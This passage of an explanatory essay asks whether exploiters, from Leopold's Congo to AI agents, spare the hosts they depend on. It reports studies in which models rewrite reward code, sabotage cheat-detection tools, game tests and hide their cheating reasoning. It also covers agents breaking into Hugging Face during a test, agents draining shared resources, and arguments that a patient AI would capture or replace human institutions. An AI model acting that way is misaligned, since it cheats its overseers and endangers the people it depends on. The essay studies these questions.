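However, Norway is an incomplete test because its government never stopped needing people. Norwegians still pay high taxes, which cover most public spending, and they still staff the country's schools, offices and army. The fund's spending rule preserves some of that dependence, because the government may use only a small part of its oil money each year and has to raise the rest of its budget from taxpayers.

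### Needing people's work but not their welfare

A century earlier, the ruler of the Congo badly needed its people and ruined them anyway. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. It lost money at first, but in the 1890s demand for bicycle and car tyres created a rubber boom, and rubber vines grew wild in its forests. Rubber exports rose from little more than a hundred tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 a year soon after 1900. The trade depended on Congolese villagers, who had to find the vines, tap them and carry the rubber out.

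Leopold's officials and the companies to which he leased land set each village a rubber quota. To enforce it, armed guards burned villages, killed people who refused and held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber. Soldiers had to account for the cartridges they used by bringing back the severed hands of people they had shot, and some cut hands off the living to make up the number. Villagers who spent most of the month gathering rubber in the forest couldn't plant enough food, and hunger and flight made epidemics worse. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of how far it fell range from about one million to ten million. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) made the higher figure famous.

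The quotas depleted even the rubber supply, because villagers under pressure to meet them cut the vines down instead of tapping them. By 1906, the territory of Abir, one of the largest companies, had so little rubber left and its people were so rebellious that Abir handed control of the territory back to the state. The historian Robert Harms has argued that the exhaustion of the vines did as much to end the system as the international campaign against it.

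The other conditions help explain Leopold's behaviour. According to Hochschild, he expected the price of rubber to fall once plantation trees in Asia and Latin America had grown, so he wanted as much wild rubber as possible before then. He was therefore planning only years ahead, and he bore almost none of the damage, since he lived in Belgium and never visited the Congo.

But a longer horizon might not have helped the villagers much, because an exploiter pays for people's welfare only as far as this raises what it can take from them. Suppose schooling and medical care cost 30 per worker. If they raise an engineer's output from 20 to 100, a selfish ruler will provide them. If they raise a rubber gatherer's output from 20 to 22, he won't, even if he means to rule for fifty years and gets all his income from gatherers. He'll keep the gatherers alive if replacing them is expensive, but he doesn't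 need their goodwill or initiative, because he can check their output by weighing the rubber.

In Belgium the same king reigned over a country with a parliament, an expanding electorate and growing industry, and he governed within those limits. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses the contrast to argue that how a ruler treats people depends on how many of them he needs to keep him in power. The king needed many people in Belgium, but in the Congo he needed little more than an army and its officers. Racism no doubt made the cruelty easier, but on this view the important difference is that he needed the Belgians' support and only the output of the Congolese.

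### States that could do without their citizens

That difference matters for a recent argument about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by observing that modern states and economies serve people fairly well, and they give two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. States and companies also can't function without people, so they have to look after them to some extent, whatever anyone intends. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may be more important, and that it's easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people.

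For states, they describe three kinds of need:

- *Labour.* A state that wants a productive economy has to educate its people and let them work. In South Korea and Taiwan, they argue, autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and this helped bring about democracy two generations later.
- *Taxes.* A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to want those earnings to grow, and it relies on most people paying without constant coercion.
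- *Soldiers and police.* Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. They can refuse, and a government that treats the population too badly risks losing the loyalty of an army that comes from it.

AI could weaken all three. If AI systems do most of the work, most income will go to whoever owns them, and governments will tax that income instead of wages. Such a government would resemble an oil state. Oil states still need people to guard their wells and police their streets, but autonomous weapons and automated surveillance might remove that need. The government could also detect protests before they grew large enough to matter, so the threat of revolt, which still gives people in the Gulf some protection, would be less effective.

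This could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to automate its army worries about a rival that has. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would lose influence even while living comfortably at first, and might eventually be unable to afford land or energy that AI-run businesses could use more profitably.

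They make a similar argument about culture, close to the comparison with parasites. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how much harm ideologies do. If AI systems could sustain and spread an ideology without human believers, that limit would no longer apply.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), whose title alludes to the resource curse. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then replace people further up, until the powerful earn their money from AI and have little reason to invest in anyone else. They mainly fear that a small elite will no longer need other people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose control too. Drago and Laine want AI tools that make workers more valuable instead of replacing them, wider access to the technology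 and stronger democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI-related disasters, partly so that governments have less reason to put AI under the control of a few.

In both arguments, the exploiters are human institutions, and AI substitutes for their hosts. Whether AI systems could themselves do without people is a separate question.

### How far the argument holds

People may remain necessary for much longer than either work suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, however fast the laboratories advance, and that much human work will shift to directing and checking AI systems. If so, governments will still need taxpayers, and voters will have time to respond. But their forecast is about the speed of change and the limits that people choose to put on it, and Kulveit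 and colleagues expect competition to weaken such limits.

Even when exploiters needed people, that need may not have protected them much. The Congo Free State needed its villagers' labour, as did every slave plantation and feudal estate. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done terrible things to people they relied on, but reply that reliance still gave people some influence and that systems which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That is fairly weak protection, since in the Congo it meant only that the villagers' deaths set some limit on what Leopold could take.

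Some groups do well without being needed. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and don't serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because 18-year-olds were being sent to Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. These examples suggest that rights can long outlast the need behind them. They are less reassuring about a society in which hardly anyone is needed, because today's pensioners have working children, workers expect to grow old, and elections still rely on human officials to count the votes and human soldiers who might have to enforce the result.

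In online discussions of both works, people often reply that AI assistants that truly served their users would warn them in time, and that the users could then act together. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that seeing the problem would be enough. Someone who fully understood it could still lose a job to a cheaper system, and a government that tried to slow down would still have rivals. Like a herdsman on Hardin's pasture, each would need the others to hold back too.

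Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds could make up for lost wages, but it could also make people more dependent on the state just as the state comes to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this remedy as shifting the burden from the economy to politics. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, accept much of their argument and propose a "token tax" on the use of AI, which providers would pay as a percentage of each sale to a final customer. Because the tax would be due where people use the AI, a company couldn't avoid it by moving its patents to a tax haven, as the drug company did.

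Such a tax would preserve some of a government's need for its people, since it could collect the tax only if they had money to spend on AI. But if most of that money came from the government, it would get back ten cents of every dollar it handed out, which would give it little reason to hand out more. Irwin and colleagues want the tax in place before AI replaces many workers, while governments still have an incentive to pass it. Norway was in a similar position when it found oil, because its voters could still decide who would get the money.

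## How present AI agents treat what they depend on

Armed groups and governments need people for work, taxes and protection. What a present AI system needs is less clear. It can't run without electricity, computers and a company willing to pay for them, but this dependence affects its behaviour only if something in the system or its training responds to it. The robot vacuum cleaner, for example, depended on its owner but still learned to drive backward.

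### One episode at a time

Companies train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, from first step to final score, is called an *episode* and can last seconds or hours.

Suppose an AI system is asked to repair some software, and the grader runs tests on the result. The system can get full marks by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. To do this, it needs a working computer until the end of the episode and a grader that accepts the result. Its score stays the same even if the software fails a month later and ruins the company that uses it. The next episode usually starts with a fresh copy of the files, so damage done within the episode disappears too.

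Such a system may resemble Olson's autocrat who thinks only about the next year, but a fixed end date doesn't rule out restraint. If a host yields 5% of its value per period, and an exploiter will be there for exactly 20 periods and cares equally about all of them, the exploiter does best by sparing the host for 19 periods and seizing it in the last. This brings in 1.95 times the host's value, compared with 1 times its value for seizing it immediately. Similarly, a system that aimed only at its score would look after the computer it was working on for as long as the score depended on that computer, and would have no reason to look after anything later.

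Researchers disagree about whether trained systems aim at their score. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, but needn't become the system's goal. A system that earned high scores by rewriting tests may only have a habit of rewriting tests. It would then have no horizon in Olson's sense, because it wouldn't be weighing present gains against later ones. It would be no safer for its host, because the habit would continue even when the host was in danger.

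Two experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that a model that learns to cheat in training can also misbehave in other ways. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of about 33,000 trials, although it had never practised doing so. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. When they later asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

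The sabotage resembles what Robinson's theory would predict of a threatened ruler, who weakens the part of the host that could end his rule. It earned the model no reward in that episode, so a short horizon can't fully explain it.

### Four agents and a shared reserve

A more direct test is to give AI agents a resource they will need again later. (An *agent* here is a language model that reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and then faces the result.) In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model share a simulated energy reserve.

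Each of the four agents needs 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a night, but what it produces by day leaves it 2.75 short, so together they are 11 short. An agent can cut its use by up to 3 kilowatt-hours or draw on a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 and starts half full. The power grid covers whatever is still missing, at a high cost.

The reserve refills by day in the way a fish stock grows. With *S* kilowatt-hours in it, it regains

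*rS*(1 − *S*/60)

where *r* is the refill rate. This is largest when the reserve is half full, and falls to nothing when it is full or empty. Heavy use also wears the reserve out, so that it can hold less.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned it that drawing the reserve down heavily "lowers its future capacity for everyone, including you", but didn't ask it to cooperate or to protect the reserve. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents didn't know this. The researchers ran each of three model families ten times in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

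The table shows how far below half full (adjusted for wear) the reserve was on average. A gap of 0 means it never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| | Plenty | Just enough | Some scarcity | More scarcity | More scarcity, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the reserve can regain in a day (kWh) | 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
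| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All three models left the reserve in good condition when it could cover their needs, and overdrew it when it couldn't. In the fourth column, the agents emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between round 14 and round 20 depending on the model. An empty reserve doesn't refill by itself, and the agents didn't put enough back to revive it. More than nine tenths of the grid power they had to use came in the second half of the runs.

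Even under the greater scarcity, each agent needed to switch off only about half a kilowatt-hour a night, or 5% of its demand, to keep the reserve going. In the first twelve rounds, the GPT agents requested only about 4% more than the most the reserve could regain. But even a small excess compounds, because below half full the reserve regains less as it shrinks. At this refill rate, a half-full reserve regains 9.17 kilowatt-hours a day, while one that has fallen to 10 kilowatt-hours regains only about 5.

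### Impatient or mistaken?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested players would do in the same situation, assuming that a kilowatt-hour from the grid is twice as bad as one switched off. With a discount factor of 0.95, these players kept the reserve at least half full even under the greater scarcity. With a discount factor of 0.90, at which a loss six or seven rounds away counts half as much as the same loss now, they left gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 at the two levels of scarcity. The models' gaps match discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92.

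Like the AI agents, the calculated players each bore only part of the damage and had the grid as a substitute. These conditions weakened their dependence on the reserve but did not make draining it inevitable. A player who looked far enough ahead and understood the reserve would have spared it even without caring about the other three, as the dependence argument implies, but the AI agents did not behave this way.

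The agents may not have been impatient, however. The same pattern could come from poor planning, misunderstanding how the reserve refills or failing to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. One of the six conditions counts against impatience as the full explanation. The reserve refilled faster in that condition, but the agents also needed more, so it was as scarce as in the fourth column. Self-interested players with a discount factor of 0.90, the degree of impatience that fits the other runs, would have left a gap of only 0.19, but the models left gaps of 0.63 to 0.72.

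The runs with more reasoning are also hard to interpret. Letting the models think for longer reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10, as we would expect if Gemini had misunderstood the reserve. But longer thinking made no clear difference to GPT or Grok, and even Gemini's reserve fell below half full on average at some point.

The experiment also made restraint difficult in ways that the real world might not. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small models in their families. The agents couldn't talk to each other and saw only the current readings, not what anyone had drawn before. They therefore couldn't know whether others were holding back, as the villagers of Törbel could by counting their neighbours' cows. And because the grid always supplied the rest, an agent that helped empty the reserve never lost power. The study doesn't include a version without the grid, which would show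 whether greater need makes the agents more careful.

### Fishing villages made of language models

In GovSim, a 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (*Cooperate or Collapse*), five copies of a model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. The five can therefore take 10 tons each every month without depleting the lake. Most of the models available at the time let the stock collapse, and only the largest could sustain it for the full 12 months.

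*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment and found the same pattern, though with only three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, lasted the whole year. Five copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each. By holding back, each could have caught 120 tons over the year.

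Adding one sentence kept several of the weaker models from emptying the lake. It said that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be fewer fish next month. With it, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months and caught the full 120 tons per agent. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, whose fish stocks had collapsed within two months without the sentence, also lasted the year, but two older Llama 2 models still emptied the lake at once. The sentence is meant to make agents consider what would happen if everyone did the same. But it also gives them the sustainable catch, so it may have worked mainly by supplying a number they had failed to work out.

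Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which the agents shared a house where rubbish piled up and each had to decide how much to clear away. The mathematics was the same as in the fishing version, but nearly all the models now succeeded, including most of those that had emptied the lake. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns. If they had been restraining themselves because they had calculated what they needed, changing the story should have made little difference.

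Talking helped when enough of the agents were careful from the start. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 persuaded a single GPT-4o-mini to cut its catch from 20 tons to 10, and the fish stock survived. When two of the five agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini, the stock survived in only one run out of three. With three or four copies, the fish were usually gone before the first conversation.

### A king with every reason to hold back

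All these agents shared their resource as equals, so each bore only part of the damage. Olson would expect an agent powerful enough to decide the outcome alone to take better care of the resource. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a game where one of four agents is king.

The game starts with a pool of $120. Whatever the agents leave in it doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120, for at most 12 rounds. The three "peasants" can take up to $30 each. The king then sees what they took and may take everything that remains. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If each peasant takes $15 a round, a king who also takes $15 earns 20 a round, or 240 over the game, while a king who takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 and ends the game.

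The king therefore has what Olson calls an encompassing interest. He also knows how many rounds remain, and nobody can overthrow him. Even so, with most models, the king destroyed the pool. The table gives the share of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. A "boss" also moves last but can take no more than $30.

| | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie about the pool |
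|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the table, kept the pool going under a boss but lost it in about four rounds under a king. For GPT-5, limiting what the strongest agent could take was enough to save the pool. In the runs Borah shows where GPT-4o and o3 lasted to the end, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as an exploiter with a known end date would.

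The kings' mistakes don't seem to come from ignorance of the rules. Borah gave six of the models separate questions about the game, and all six picked the strategy that yields the most over several rounds at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in each of 50 questions, but as king it took nearly everything in the first round. So a model can identify what endangers its host in one setting and still do it in another. This is a problem for the dependence argument that hardly arises in the human cases, because the argument relies on the assumption that an exploiter who knows its own interest will act on it.

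### Rules, reputations and crowds

Need alone didn't make most of these agents hold back, so we now look at what did. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents fish a common stock and have to discover for themselves how their catches affect it. They can punish each other, at a loss to themselves. In the full version, they also see how well others are doing, so they can copy the most successful, and they vote each round on a group rule written in ordinary language. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

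Groups whose agents could neither vote nor copy each other lasted about 16 rounds on average. Copying alone raised this only to about 18, since the agents who look most successful at first are often overfishing. Voting alone raised it to 27, and to 38 in groups whose agents started out with selfish attitudes. Voting didn't help every model, though; GPT-4o lasted only about 17 rounds with it. Some groups of smaller models that started out with altruistic attitudes starved because they caught too little.

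Reputation had a larger effect in Ren, Fu and colleagues' *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025). Twenty agents, mostly copies of GPT-4o-mini, played three games in which each could gain at others' expense, including one about whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. By the end, between 85% and 98% cooperated with a system that let them rate each other, gossip and choose their partners, compared with between 9% and 19% without it. But none of the games involved a resource that could run out. The agents could also cut off anyone with a bad reputation, which is harder when they all share a resource such as a lake.

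AI agents did worse at sharing a resource in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to write strategies for sharing a resource, with instructions either to be selfish or to favour the group. They then simulated 512 users who each ran one of these strategies and tended to copy the choices of users who earned more. The users' agents achieved 91% of the best possible result in groups of four but 15% in groups of 64, where about four fifths of the users had switched to selfish instructions. Each user bore a much smaller share of the damage in the large groups, as with Hardin's herdsmen.

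Something similar has already happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues report that so many programs collecting training data for language models made requests to small code-hosting websites at once that some of the sites went offline. The companies wanted the sites' data, but each had little reason to slow down for the sake of the others.

Agents preserved a shared resource more often when they had a stated limit, a rule they had voted for, or a small enough group. Limiting the most powerful agent also helped in some cases. Ostrom found much the same among villagers and fishers. These changes worked by letting agents know what was safe, making it easier to rely on others, or taking away the power to do the worst damage. They did not make the agents need the resource more.

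None of these experiments includes the most capable models of late 2026, so it is hard to know what stronger models would do. Larger models did better than small ones in GovSim, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, often came close to the 50-round limit in Gupta and colleagues' experiment when fish were plentiful. But GPT-5 failed as king where the older GPT-4o succeeded. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that models trained to reason contributed less to a common fund than some ordinary models, and more often avoided paying to punish those who gave nothing. Greater ability may help an agent see why the group should hold back, but also that it could leave the restraint to others.

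### Knowing that a hack is unwanted

People often reject a hack because it feels out of bounds, even if no rule forbids it and nobody would catch them. Schneier doubts that AI systems will do the same. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), and again in *A Hacker's Mind*, he argues that they lack the context, norms and values that people take for granted, and so will find solutions that people wouldn't consider. One of his examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. An AI system asked to design an engine that performs well and passes the tests might find the same trick without realizing it was cheating.

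This describes the vacuum cleaner well but no longer describes language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing about cheating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had repeatedly gamed its tests, sometimes by tampering with the code that measured its performance. When METR later asked the model whether the user had wanted this, it answered no all ten times. OpenAI's researchers found models planning such cheats openly in their written reasoning. When the researchers penalised a model for this reasoning, it kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

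Schneier seems to have been right to expect the hacks, but wrong about what such systems would understand. People who game rules are not so different. A tax adviser usually knows that parliament didn't intend a loophole, and uses it anyway. Someone who holds back may do so out of conscience or fear of disgrace, and it is uncertain how far models have a counterpart to either.

Clear instructions can partly restrain AI models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the tasks drawn from real software projects. On a set of simpler tasks, it cheated far less when the researchers told it firmly to stop and report any faulty test. This is encouraging, but such restraint depends on someone foreseeing the problem and writing the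 right instruction.

A model could also understand that a hack is unwanted without understanding that it endangers the host. Rewriting one test harms one piece of software, and a model that recognizes this as cheating might still have no idea what would happen if millions of copies did it every day.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

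The incident is weak evidence about how AI agents treat what they depend on. The agents had no evident need of Hugging Face that might have made them spare it, and the company survived, so the incident doesn't show how they would treat a host whose collapse would make them lose their score. They did need their developer's permission to go on running, but the pause came after the test was over, and nothing that METR reported suggests that they expected it or that it would have mattered to them if they had. If METR is right about the motive, the incident is consistent with agents concerned with their score in the current episode.

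## Whether more capable AI would need human institutions, and what it would do about it

An AI system with no goals beyond the current episode has no reason to spare a power station it will need next year, but a system that planned decades ahead would, at least while people still ran the power stations.

### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. An essay by the research group AI Impacts replies that the AI would lose such a conflict too:

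1. AI systems run on electricity. People operate the power plants, and they also make the parts that the grid needs whenever something breaks.
2. The processors last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few firms at each step.
3. Much of what those firms know exists only in their engineers' heads. Other organisations have found it hard to copy.
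4. An AI that killed everyone would therefore destroy what keeps it running.

The essay considers several ways the AI might do without human institutions. It might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding until it tried, and people would notice the attempt. It may be able to lie convincingly about its aims, but hiding a chip factory would be much harder. It might also persuade or force people with the right skills to work for it, but there are many of them, all over the world, so this would be harder than winning over a small group it had chosen.

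AI Impacts adds that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them would have no reason to avoid dooming itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power. The essay doesn't rule out that an AI would kill people even if this doomed it too, since some people kill others and then themselves.

This is a good answer to the idea that an AI like today's could gain by killing everyone overnight, but it doesn't show how long people would remain safe. One reader commented that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The reader also thought the essay exaggerated the AI's difficulties because it never treated them as problems to be solved.

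The claim that people would notice a test is also incomplete, because companies may carry out the test themselves if it is profitable. A chipmaker that managed to run its factories without staff would have no reason to keep this secret, and its investors would welcome it.

### When could AI do without people?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined the point at which AI would no longer need human institutions. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls an AI population *self-sufficient* when it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that the AI systems rely on. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips, build power plants and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within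 five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

Ability alone isn't enough to meet Cotra's definition. If AI systems could run every power plant but people were still running the plants, the systems might not be able to build the necessary robots in time after a sudden plague. She expects the gap between AI being able to do the work and doing it to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years.

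Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars and robots, debated this forecast with her in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this largely on how slowly machines spread in the physical world. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose delivery robots worked well, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

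Lee thinks self-sufficient AI would need far better humanoid robots than today's. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. Lee expects that producing 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that they are of little use mainly because of poor software. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly.

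The time needed to build enough robots depends on how many are needed and how long they last. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, but will pass 100 million only in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Ten years of doubling could therefore be enough by Cotra's account, which refers to millions of robots, but not by Lee's. If each robot broke down for good after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any one time in the tenth year.

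They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this work by then, since automating it is profitable. The systems may also learn so well that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

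Cotra and Lee both think that AI will come to need far fewer people before it can do without them altogether. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She asks Lee to imagine a population of AI systems that needs only a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee agrees that such workers could keep an AI society going a decade or more before robots could replace them, but thinks it would take tens of millions of them. Lee argues that if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the other 1%, and the same goes for countless other places. Cotra cares about the number because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people could rely on volunteers or people it had coerced.

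Cotra and Lee each say what would change their mind over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency to take longer if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines didn't take over more of the work of making chips and power. She would also like to see graphs of how good robotic hands are and how fast factories produce humanoid robots. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if cheap, reliable humanoid robots multiplied quickly, even ones with clumsy hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If specialised robots improved rapidly but few humanoid ones appeared, he would see this as a sign that people remained essential.

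These observations would have little bearing on one of Cotra's other scenarios, in which highly intelligent AI systems use human laboratory staff to develop tiny self-replicating machines and skip most of the robots. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to invent. Nobody has a track record on such questions, so it's hard to know how much weight to give either view.

### Need that fades by degrees

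AI systems could have less reason to spare people long before they became fully self-sufficient. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it:

- At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep going alone. Output drops catastrophically, but not to zero. Farming isn't there yet, because without people every tractor would stand still.
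- At *parity*, losing the people costs no more than losing the AI systems.
- At *supremacy*, output rises when the people leave. Chess is already like this, since a person who helps a chess computer can only get in its way.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that. AI production, which includes mining, power and chipmaking, would reach both later because it requires robots.

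An exploiter may stop sparing its host well before it has an equally good substitute, since even one that yields less than half as much can be enough to end restraint. So people could stop being safe before or after the date on which AI could survive without them. An AI that could barely survive alone would lose an enormous amount by killing everyone, and might have good reason to wait.

### Four things an AI might need

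It's easy to move from "AI needs us" to "AI needs us to be doing well", but the first claim covers four different needs:

- *Physical infrastructure*, such as power plants, data centres and chip factories.
- *Human labour* to build, run and repair the infrastructure.
- *Markets and law*, which let thousands of firms in many countries supply each other without anyone directing them all.
- *Human freedom and welfare*.

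An AI could need the first without the second. Cotra calls this self-sufficiency. It could also need human labour without needing markets. Central planning worked badly in the Soviet Union, partly because planners didn't know enough about what each factory could do and factory managers had reasons to lie to them. AI systems with shared goals and a sensor on every machine might plan better, or they might find that some version of prices and contracts still worked best.

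Needing people's labour doesn't mean needing them to be free or healthy either, as rubber collection in the Congo Free State showed. Skilled work can also be forced, even though an engineer's output is harder to measure than a rubber collector's. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police put scientists and engineers to work in prison design offices, where the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed one of the Soviet Union's best bombers. These prisoners ate much better than those in ordinary labour camps, and some won their release through their work. Their captors had reason to treat them better, but not to free them before the work was done.

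Lee's workers in earpieces would be easier to control than Soviet engineers, because the AI would have the knowledge and they would only supply the hands. (He says he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.)

### Preserve, capture or replace

An exploiter that depends on a host can leave the host in good condition, take control of it, or find a way to do without it. Companies do all three to their suppliers. Apple relied on Intel's processors for its Macs from 2006, so it had a strong reason to want Intel to make good ones. During those years it also learned to design its own, and in 2020 it began to replace Intel's.

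An AI could *preserve* human institutions. It could *capture* them by gaining control over governments, companies or the people who run the power grid, while those people kept working. Or it could *replace* them with machines. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work, so an AI might capture institutions first and use their resources to replace them later.

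In Olson's model, a longer horizon makes an exploiter more likely to spare its host. But capture and replacement are investments, and a longer horizon makes those more attractive too. Suppose an AI system gets 5 a year from human institutions if it leaves them alone, or 60 once if it uses them up. Taking control of them costs 30 and raises the yearly gain to 7, because nobody can then switch the system off or change the terms. Replacing them costs 60 and raises the gain to 8. With these invented figures, the choices are worth the following:

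| Discount factor | Use up | Preserve | Capture | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | **60** | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.92 | 60 | **62.5** | 57.5 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 100 | **110** | 100 |
| 0.98 | 60 | 250 | 320 | **340** |

A system plunders its host when it is least patient and preserves it when it is slightly more patient. Above a discount factor of about 0.93, capture is the better choice, and above about 0.97 the system gains most by replacing people. Preservation is the best choice in only a small range here because capture and replacement take fairly few resources. If both took ten times as many, a system would preserve its host up to a discount factor of about 0.993. If controlling people brought in nothing extra, it would not be worthwhile for even the most patient system.

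This weakens the AI Impacts argument, which relies on the AI having long-term goals. Those goals would give it a reason not to kill people it still needs, but also a reason to stop needing them. A captured host survives, so the gaming would be bounded, but only in the weakest sense the dependence argument allows, and people would have lost the power to repair the damage.

### An agent that secures its own reward

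The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably go as far as replacement. Their paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) is about an agent that learns how the world works and plans far ahead to get as much reward as possible.

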